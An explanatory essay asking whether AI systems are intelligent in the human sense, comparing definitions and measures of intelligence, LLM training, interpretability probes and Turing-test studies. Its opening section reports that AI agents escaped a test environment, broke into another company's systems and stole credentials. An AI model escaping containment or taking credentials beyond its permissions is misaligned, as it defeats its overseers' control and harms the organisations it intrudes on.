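# Can AI systems be called intelligent in the human sense?

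## What does "intelligent in the human sense" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as reasoning, using language and solving problems. People have asked since the field began whether such machines are intelligent in the way people are. The question became a public dispute in July 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The journalist Casey Newton, in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, took the break-in as a sign that the abilities of these systems were growing faster than their makers' control over them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, interviewed by Brangham and Norris in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, called the same agents "fundamentally not actually that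 smart" and said that nobody can simply tell them not to steal credentials and have them understand the order.

Marcus and Newton disagree less than they seem to. In the same interview, Marcus said the systems were getting more powerful because developers had added loops that make them try again until they get something right. He was judging the systems' comprehension, while Newton was judging what they could bring about. In everyday speech, "intelligent" can refer to either.

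### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls an AI system intelligent in the human sense might mean only that it is human-level, which means that its results are as good as people's, whatever process it uses. Or they might mean that it is human-like, which means that it works by processes similar to people's and shows similar patterns of error and learning. The most ambitious reading is that the system also has the rest of a human mind, with feelings, drives of its own and conscious experience.

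A system can exceed human performance at a task without resembling a human in other ways. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive, but it does so by switching binary circuits, whereas a person recalls times tables and carries digits. Nobody supposes that the calculator cares about the answer, and people do not usually call it intelligent, since it can do nothing else. The term "human-level AI" normally implies general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

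Chess once looked like a better test, because good play seemed to require judgement. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, whereas a grandmaster examines very few and relies on recognising familiar patterns. Later game programs learned from play and relied less on brute search, but they too could depart from human habits, sometimes to their advantage. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes a highly effective move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. A professional would almost never have chosen that move, but professionals later adopted it.

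Current agents are the hard case because their competence is broad. Lin reports that PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads scientific papers, outperformed PhD-level specialists on a set of expert questions about the literature, with 85.2% precision against their 73.8%, even though the specialists had the whole internet and up to a week for each set of questions. But *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that models able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a combination hard to imagine in a mathematician. This unevenness is called jaggedness.

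Language models also learn differently from people. According to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Large Language Models*, children come to grasp other people's beliefs between about three and seven, through pretend play, shared attention and conversation. Language models pick up the same skill almost entirely from text, and need several orders of magnitude more language than a child before it begins to appear. But judging whether a machine does something as people do it requires knowing how people do it, and psychologists disagree about how people understand others' beliefs. Some hold that people apply an informal theory of how minds work, others that they imagine themselves in the other person's place, and others that they do both.

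A human mind also has feelings and desires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a widely read account of the July events in which agents grew giddy, "desperately wanted" things and died. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes at length the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who replied that agents experience nothing and were never alive. Seth also denied that they "figure things out", but this does not follow from the absence of feeling, since a chess program with no inner life can still find checkmate. Lin proposes reserving words such as "belief" and "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, so that describing an agent's aim implies nothing about what it felt.

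A discussion of intelligence can set aside the separate question of consciousness. Experiments can already test a model's competence, but researchers have no agreed measure of consciousness to look for inside a model, and van Duijn and colleagues consider a model's reports of an inner life weak evidence.

Even when they set consciousness aside, experts mean different things by "intelligent". Nguyen contrasts two pioneers of neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton thinks today's language models understand language as people do, while Yann LeCun rates current AI below a house cat because he thinks it plans and reasons poorly and does not understand the world. Nguyen argues that the two are attending to different facets of intelligence, and that using separate words for those facets would resolve much of the conflict. Nguyen is probably right about the word "intelligent", but part of the disagreement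 is factual, since tests can decide whether a system can plan.

### From text predictor to agent

The systems in dispute are built around large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

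In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network text and compare each prediction with the actual next token. They usually measure the error with cross-entropy, which for a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct token. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.11; if it gave 0.01, the error is about 4.6. An automatic procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. The network acquires whatever regularities help it predict, including those of grammar and geography, without anyone entering them by hand.

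To write, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Depending on the settings, it may always pick the most likely token or sometimes pick less likely ones, so any answer is one of many the model could have given.

A pretrained network continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and their preferences become a reward signal used to adjust the weights again. Developers also reward models for solving problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a filter that can be removed to leave a neutral model.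 For example, the official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has filters that interrupt answers on politically sensitive subjects, but part of the censorship is in the weights, which outside groups have had to retrain or edit to reduce it.

Conversations do not change a model's weights, which are fixed once training ends. Lin distinguishes three places where information can then be stored: the weights, the context (the text the model is currently processing, which has a limited length), and outside stores such as logs and databases, from which software can copy material back into the context. When a chat assistant seems to remember a user from last month, the memory is normally in an outside store.

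On its own, an LLM only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called a harness runs it in a loop of choosing, acting and observing, which van Duijn and colleagues write as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". For example, suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program. The harness writes a prompt that contains the task and a list of tools, such as a way to run commands. The model responds with text that requests a test run. The harness runs the test and adds the error message to the prompt, and the model then proposes a change to the code. The harness makes the change, runs the test again and reports the result. This continues until the model signals that the job is done or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. The loop can run without a person stepping in, although each of the model's moves is still a string of predicted tokens.

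The computer scientist Cal Newport describes the same cycle as "Ask → Act → Report" and thinks it a poor way to build machines that act. *Has AI Gone Rogue?* argues that a model trained to guess missing words produces what is plausible, and that a plausible plan may break norms any junior engineer would take for granted. Newport allows that later training helps, but considers it too crude to instil such norms. His account is a fair description of pretraining, but it leaves out too much about the finished agent. Later training favours answers that people approve of or that pass a check, and the loop lets the model correct a plan when its actions don't work as expected. Lin lists the idea that LLMs are "just next-token predictors" among the common misconceptions, because it mistakes the training objective for a full description of the deployed system.

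The loop also makes it harder to say what is supposed to be intelligent. An agent may keep a file of notes and consult it hundreds of times, while the model inside it retains nothing between calls except what the harness puts back in the context. Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar case in people, proposing in 1998 that a notebook its owner reliably consults can be part of the owner's mind because it serves as memory. Whether or not one accepts that, the model and harness together may have a capacity that the bare model lacks, so the two need to be judged separately.

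### From test results to capacities

Since Noam Chomsky's work of 1965, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the expression of that capacity under particular conditions. A test score records performance on one occasion, and it can understate or overstate competence. A child who grasps other people's beliefs may fail a test because the question is confusingly worded. A pretrained model may fail the same test because it cannot produce the required format, even though it gives the right ending the highest probability. A model may also pass because the test and its answers were in its training text. Van Duijn and colleagues note that comparisons with people can also be unfair when human participants get instructions and practice rounds but the model gets only the question.

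How people use a model can matter as much as the model itself. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then combined the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources, so judging GPT-4 by the first trial alone would have underestimated its usefulness.

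The same caution applies to the dispute over the July agents. An agent stole credentials, but the theft alone does not show whether it could understand an order against stealing them, and neither would a fluent explanation of the order.

To look beyond scores, van Duijn and colleagues separate three kinds of evidence, using a classic test from child psychology as an example. A boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The test-taker has to say where Maxi will look for it. Behavioural evidence consists of this answer and the answers to altered versions of the story, such as one with transparent cupboard doors. It is available for any system and allows direct comparison with people, but a right answer may come from memory or a superficial cue.

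Representational evidence concerns what information the network holds while it processes the story. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small program they train to read some property from the network's internal activity. If one probe can recover where the chocolate is and another where Maxi thinks it is, the network represents the two separately, but it might not use the difference. To get mechanistic evidence that it does, researchers change the internal record of Maxi's belief from blue to green and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Zhu and colleagues did something similar in 2024 with two fairly small language models. Their probes distinguished a character's belief from the true state of affairs, and shifting the internal activity along the directions the probes had found changed the models' performance on belief tasks, including tasks the probes hadn't been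 trained on.

A powerful probe may work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. This was the worry about a well-known 2023 experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board or the rules. Their probes recovered the positions of the pieces from inside the network, and when they edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. But the probes were complex enough to have done some of the computing. Nanda and colleagues then showed that the network did keep track of the board. A much simpler, linear probe could recover the positions if it was trained to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, which the first researchers had not thought to try.

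Evidence of this depth is scarce because gathering it requires access to a model's weights, which restricts most outside researchers to small models and narrow tasks. When companies examine their own leading models, others can seldom repeat the work. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues found almost no research on the internal representations of agents studied in action, and none on their mechanisms. Claims about how such agents reach their results therefore rest mainly on their behavior and on inference from simpler models whose internals researchers have been able to examine.

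## How is intelligence defined and measured?

Anyone who infers intelligence from behaviour needs some prior idea of what intelligence is. Nguyen cites a collection of about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Those that have most influenced the measurement of AI fall into four groups, which define intelligence as success at reaching goals in many environments, efficient learning, the abilities that human intelligence tests measure, or the mental processes people use. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

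### Success across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, compared definitions of intelligence that psychologists had proposed over the previous century. Many described an individual who achieves some goal in surroundings not fully known in advance. Legg and Hutter reduced the idea to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

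To make this exact, Legg and Hutter used a set-up from reinforcement learning, in which an environment responds to each of an agent's actions with an observation and a reward from 0 to 1. Rewards take the place of spoken instructions, much as treats do for a dog. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, then sees the result and earns a reward if it guessed right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

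The agent's "universal intelligence" combines its expected rewards in all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Here Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the intelligence score, and π is the agent, or strictly the rule by which it chooses actions based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of that length.

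There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already assume this principle. A person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 gets credit for answering 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

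Narrow systems usually score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, because the crude program would earn a little reward in almost every environment. They were unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

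However, a specialist in something simple can score higher than a generalist, although the definition was supposed to capture breadth. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 2^(−1) = 1/2 and 2^(−3) = 1/8. A specialist that earns 1 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each environment scores 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.375.

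The full sum has the same bias. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. In an ordinary programming language, 100 bits is about a dozen characters, which is too few to describe chess, let alone a job.

The length of a program also depends on its language or, in theoretical terms, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice matters little when measuring the complexity of a piece of data, because changing the machine alters the length by at most a fixed number of bits. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can drastically change an agent's universal intelligence score. They described an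 environment in which one opening move brings full reward forever and another brings none. If a contrived machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that makes the first move scores above 0.999 and every agent that makes the second scores below 0.001. Other contrived machines can put an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top score, or put AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be optimal, arbitrarily close to the bottom. Such machines are plainly unnatural, but Leike and Hutter knew of no satisfactory way to say which machine is the natural one.

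Critics have also questioned the definition's foundations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that the definition fits poorly where there is no clear environment, goal or reward, as when a model generates a picture. This objection is fair for image generators but weaker for AI agents, which pursue goals by acting and observing.

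No program can compute K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter presented their formula as a definition rather than a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that building a practical test from it was not straightforward.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) turns related mathematics into a usable test by replacing the idealised computer with a small language model. The system under test is given the start of a sequence, such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O (the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols, in order), and has to supply the next five terms. To measure a sequence's difficulty, a program searches for hints that enable the small model to continue it, such as "chemical elements". A hint's score is the number of bits needed to encode it, given the start of the sequence, plus the base-2 logarithm of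 the number of tokens the small model processes. The lowest score found is the sequence's difficulty. Researchers can therefore estimate how hard a question is before any person or machine has solved it.

With the small model Qwen3-14B as the reference, 51 of 151 generated sequences passed all the checks. Twelve language models attempted them and succeeded less often on harder sequences (a rank correlation of −0.79). The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated success rate below one in three on sequences with a difficulty of about 190 bits or more, and the hardest sequence reached 380 bits. Models tended to fail on sequences that required many transformation steps but little factual recall. The test covers only sequences, in English and mostly from Western culture. The reference machine still has to be chosen, but here the choice is explicit and ties difficulty to knowledge that people have.

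### Efficiency of learning

Legg and Hutter's formula does not measure where an agent's skill came from. The AI researcher François Chollet based a rival definition on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain almost any level of skill at a task by supplying unlimited practice or by building the solution in. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at tasks that involve something new.

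In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × D / (P + X) ]

θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula. The remaining quantities all compare lengths of programs. P stands for priors, the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before training. X is experience, the relevant and new information the system receives during training, relative to the length of that solution. D is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution still missing for someone who has both the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases.

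If that shortest program also handles the test cases, D is zero and the task contributes nothing. Chollet gives an example in which the shortest program fails. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Legg and Hutter reward agents for assuming that the world is simple, but Chollet warns that the simplest account of the past may leave out what a learner needs later.

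The formula gives a higher score to a system that learns the same skill with less practice. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, one after 10 trials and the other after 1,000. Suppose also that D is 0.5 and P is 0.2 for both, and that each trial offers relevant new information worth 0.01. The fast learner's experience is 0.1, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 1.67. The slow learner's experience is 10, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 10), or about 0.05. The fast learner scores 34 times as high, although an ordinary test at the end of training would not distinguish the two. It does not score 100 times as high because the formula also adds P, what each system knew at the start, to its experience.

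Language models are awkward to score in this way because the learner could be either the training procedure or the model itself. Chollet separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces. In his example of a procedure that trains networks to play games, the procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is its product. By analogy, the intelligence behind an LLM would belong to its training procedure, which needed trillions of tokens. But an LLM can also pick up a task from a few examples in its context, so one could treat the model as the learner and the contents of its weights as priors. In both cases, the training data counts against the system to the extent that it is relevant to the task. An informative test would therefore use tasks where that data helps little.

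Chollet designed such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that people have from early in life. This includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things act towards goals, as well as small numbers and basic geometry. Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, relies on shortest programs, which nobody can compute in general, and Hernández-Orallo notes that ARC does not use the formula. The designers made most of the puzzles by hand and set their difficulty according to how well people did on them.

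Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one, and not everyone agrees that intelligence is mainly a matter of efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Ng imagines an LLM with fixed weights and no randomness that always solves a certain kind of problem. It cannot learn, yet Ng would call it intelligent in that domain and treat speed of learning as a separate dimension. Legg and Hutter had raised the same difficulty by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may adapt faster but makes mistakes that the adult knows to avoid. Ordinary usage allows either answer, so when one person calls a model brilliant and another calls it stupid, one may be judging what it can do and the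 other how it learns.

### The abilities in human intelligence tests

Psychologists measure human intelligence by comparing people with one another. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Researchers often estimate *g* with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this combination typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human scores. *g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

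Psychologists agree more about the pattern of correlations than about its cause. *g* may be a real mental capacity, but the same correlations would appear if different tests drew on overlapping sets of skills, or if developing one ability helped to develop others. Many psychologists now use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy with *g* at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid intelligence (the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems) and crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill).

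Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned this hierarchy into a checklist for machines. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They then score models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, using tests adapted from those for people. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%:

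| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Models have improved greatly since these scores were published in October 2025, so the pattern of scores across abilities is now more informative than the totals. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points in two years, while long-term memory storage stayed at 0 because a model's weights do not change during use.

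Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that remembers nothing between sessions loses at most the 10 points for storage, so it could in principle score 90%, although a person with the same deficit would struggle to hold a job. Reynolds regards long context windows and external retrieval as ways to fake a lasting memory. This criticism is fair when scoring the model alone, but less so when scoring the model and its harness together.

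The checklist has the advantage that human test theory settled the list of abilities in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)* notes that a system therefore cannot pass by excelling on a favourable subset. But it also notes that breadth across abilities is different from success under novel conditions, which the definition does not require. The definition also leaves out autonomous action, so an AI could score 100% without being able to complete a project by itself.

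Human tests may not mean the same thing when a machine takes them. A person's score on a short reasoning test is informative because it correlates with many things the test does not cover. Krakauer examined whether AI abilities correlate in a similar way, using 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, as the tests. Scores were available for 42% of the model-benchmark combinations.

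The core analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and PhD-level science. A single factor explained 90% of the variance in their scores, well above the usual figure for people. On its face, this suggests that AI models have more of a general ability than humans do.

The figure is probably inflated because the models were released over several years. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so such a sample will yield a strong general factor even if nothing inside the models connects one skill to another. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of mixed ages because both increase with age. When Krakauer subtracted the linear trend over time from each benchmark, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so release date accounts for some of the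 pattern but not all of it.

Shared training data could account for more. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, and more and better text is likely to raise a model's scores in law, chemistry and arithmetic together. Developers also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Subtracting a time trend removes neither effect. The benchmarks are also imperfect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42% of the questions in GSM8K, the school arithmetic test in Krakauer's core set, to be invalid.

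Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, excluding the science test, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. "Reasoning models", which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in that last period. However, the 64% figure rests on four models, too few for the statistical test that Krakauer applied to the other groups. A decline from 92% to 77% on the five core benchmarks has slightly better support, with seven models in each of two periods, but one or two unusual models could still have produced it.

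Krakauer's inference that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another is also weaker than it looks. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, as these did, removing it forces the remainders of each model's scores to add up to roughly zero, so a model with positive remainders on some tests must have negative ones on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not there is a trade-off.

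Even a genuine general factor need not be intelligence. Krakauer describes an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, who studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance. They proposed to call it "artificial general achievement". Achievement is what a system has learned to do, which is what school examinations measure. Intelligence, as they use the term, includes the ability to handle problems that one has not learned to solve. The models' results resembled crystallised intelligence, with little evidence of the fluid kind. The two are hard to separate in people, because someone who knows a great deal has usually had to learn it quickly from limited experience. We cannot infer the same about a model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

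Benchmark scores also lack some of the predictive power that makes *g* useful. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports that benchmarks meant to measure intelligence, such as tests of abstract patterns, fail to predict which models people prefer or which do better at real-world tasks. The paper proposes measuring how generally and reliably a model performs instead of asking whether it is intelligent. Such measurements may help someone choose a model, but they leave open whether the model resembles a person.

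### Human-like processes

The fourth approach starts from how people think. Brenden Lake and colleagues set out an influential version in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes it as a list of capacities that Lake and colleagues think any human-like learner must start with. Two of these, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, appear in infancy. Intuitive physics includes the expectations that objects persist when out of sight and do not pass through one another. Intuitive psychology is the expectation that other people have goals and beliefs and act on them.

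Lake and colleagues add that people learn by building models of cause and effect, which let them explain events and imagine how they might have gone differently. People also think compositionally, making new ideas from familiar parts. Someone who sees one letter of an unfamiliar alphabet can usually break it into pen strokes, redraw it, and invent another letter in the same style. People also learn to learn, which means that mastering some tasks helps them master related ones faster.

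This approach compares people and machines on the same task rather than using a formula. It looks at how much practice they need, what mistakes they make and what else they can do with what they have learned. Lake and colleagues used the example of Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A well-known game-playing network had about 924 hours of practice, compared with two hours for a professional games tester, and still reached less than a tenth of the tester's score. Later networks nearly matched the human score, but only after about as much practice as the first network. A person can also switch at once to a different aim, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, whereas a network trained only to maximise points would need retraining.

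By this standard the improved networks were close to human-level at the game without being human-like. They would also score lower on Chollet's measure because of the 924 hours. The early knowledge assumed in ARC overlaps with Lake and colleagues' list, but Chollet's formula measures only how efficiently a system gains skill, whatever happens inside it, while Lake and colleagues also specify the kind of knowledge and thinking that should produce the skill.

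The main weakness of this approach is that it may treat human habits as requirements of intelligence. Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available for study, so it is hard to separate what general intelligence requires from what people happen to have. Legg and Hutter treated intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and allowed that other capacities, including some that people lack, might also produce it. A machine without intuitive physics might use a simulator instead. This would be a reason not to call the machine human-like, but would not by itself show that it was unintelligent.

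It is also hard to tell whether a system has one of the listed capacities. Bakshi describes a 2024 study of intuitive psychology by Strachan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 models matched or exceeded people on most tests about others' mental states. In the same year, Shapira and colleagues reworded such problems or presented them in unfamiliar forms, and found that models performed substantially worse. Bakshi considers the question unresolved, partly because the first study measured scores on standard problems, while the second measured how well models still performed when the problems changed. The second kind of evidence is more relevant to a claim about human-like processes, provided that people cope with the same changes.

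The families therefore license different conclusions from a good result:

| Definition | What counts as evidence | Human-level or human-like? |
|---|---|---|
| Success across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Reward earned in many environments, with simple ones weighted most | Human-level, if people take the same test; the formula itself has no human reference point |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | Skill gained at new tasks, relative to prior knowledge and experience | Human-like in speed of learning, but not necessarily in process |
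| Human test abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Scores on ten broad abilities compared with those of a well-educated adult | Human-level |
| General factor (Krakauer; Ilić and Gignac) | Correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks | Neither directly; it tests whether abilities vary together, as they do in people |
| Human-like processes (Lake and colleagues) | Learning from few examples, flexible use of what is learned, and human patterns of error | Human-like |

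## Is behaving intelligently enough to be intelligent?

Most of these definitions judge a machine by what it does. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether that is enough, or whether something could behave exactly as an intelligent being would yet have no intelligence.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether interrogators would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

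Turing accepted that a machine might fail the game because it thinks very differently from a person, so he did not treat failure as proof that a machine cannot think. He also saw that a machine would have to hide some of its strengths to pass. In one of his sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer 100 too low.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks either. He said people avoid this problem by adopting a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared his imitation game to an oral examination, in which follow-up questions show whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote.

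Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. It took longer than that for anyone to run the test properly with a machine that could pass. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Cameron Jones and Bergen (2026) gave each judge a split screen with a person on one side and an AI system on the other. The judge talked to both for five minutes and then said which was the person. In *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Dolan (2026) reports that 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online took part in the main experiments.

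Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models were told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the prompt said only that the model was taking part in a Turing test, the figures fell to 36% and 38%, respectively. In a later experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges chose GPT-5 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%, both with a persona.

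Even without the persona, both models fooled judges at least 30% of the time, the rate Turing forecast. But the scores are a poor guide to intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same weights with either prompt, and presumably the same knowledge and reasoning ability, yet its score doubled when it was told to adopt a persona. Judges also mistook ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords to stock replies, for the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, 21% of the time.

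Judges mostly made small talk and tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Jones's co-author, Benjamin Bergen, said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He added that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out for themselves how to do so. A stricter test would use expert judges who ask hard questions, as Turing's examiner does, but answering them too well would reveal that a model was a machine.

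### The argument from behaviour

In February 2026 four researchers at the same university made a broader case that does not rest on one game. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (a different Bergen) argued in *Nature* that current LLMs already have general intelligence. The argument of Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, has five steps:

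1. Individual people have general intelligence, which means abilities that are broad, covering areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and reasonably deep in each. It does not require perfection or mastery of everything, since nobody has either.
2. People recognise general intelligence in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
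3. A fair comparison applies the same standard to machines.
4. Current LLMs meet that standard, on stronger evidence than people usually demand of one another.
5. What people have and LLMs lack, such as a body or goals of their own, is not necessary for general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues treated intelligent behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not proof of it. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they wrote that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates".

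Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes an assessment that grades the evidence at three levels. The "Turing-test level" consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The "expert" level includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The "superhuman" level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In early 2026, leading models were credited with only the first two levels, but according to the same assessment, few people reach the third.

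The essay *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is a reasonable warning about the headline, but it doesn't refute most of Chen and colleagues' argument, because they could reply that people also have these abilities in different mixtures. Critics have objected more to the claim that intelligence doesn't require a body, goals or fast learning.

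### Goals, bodies and slow learning

Chen and colleagues accepted that LLMs do not form independent goals and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they denied that intelligence requires autonomy. They compared an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when consulted.

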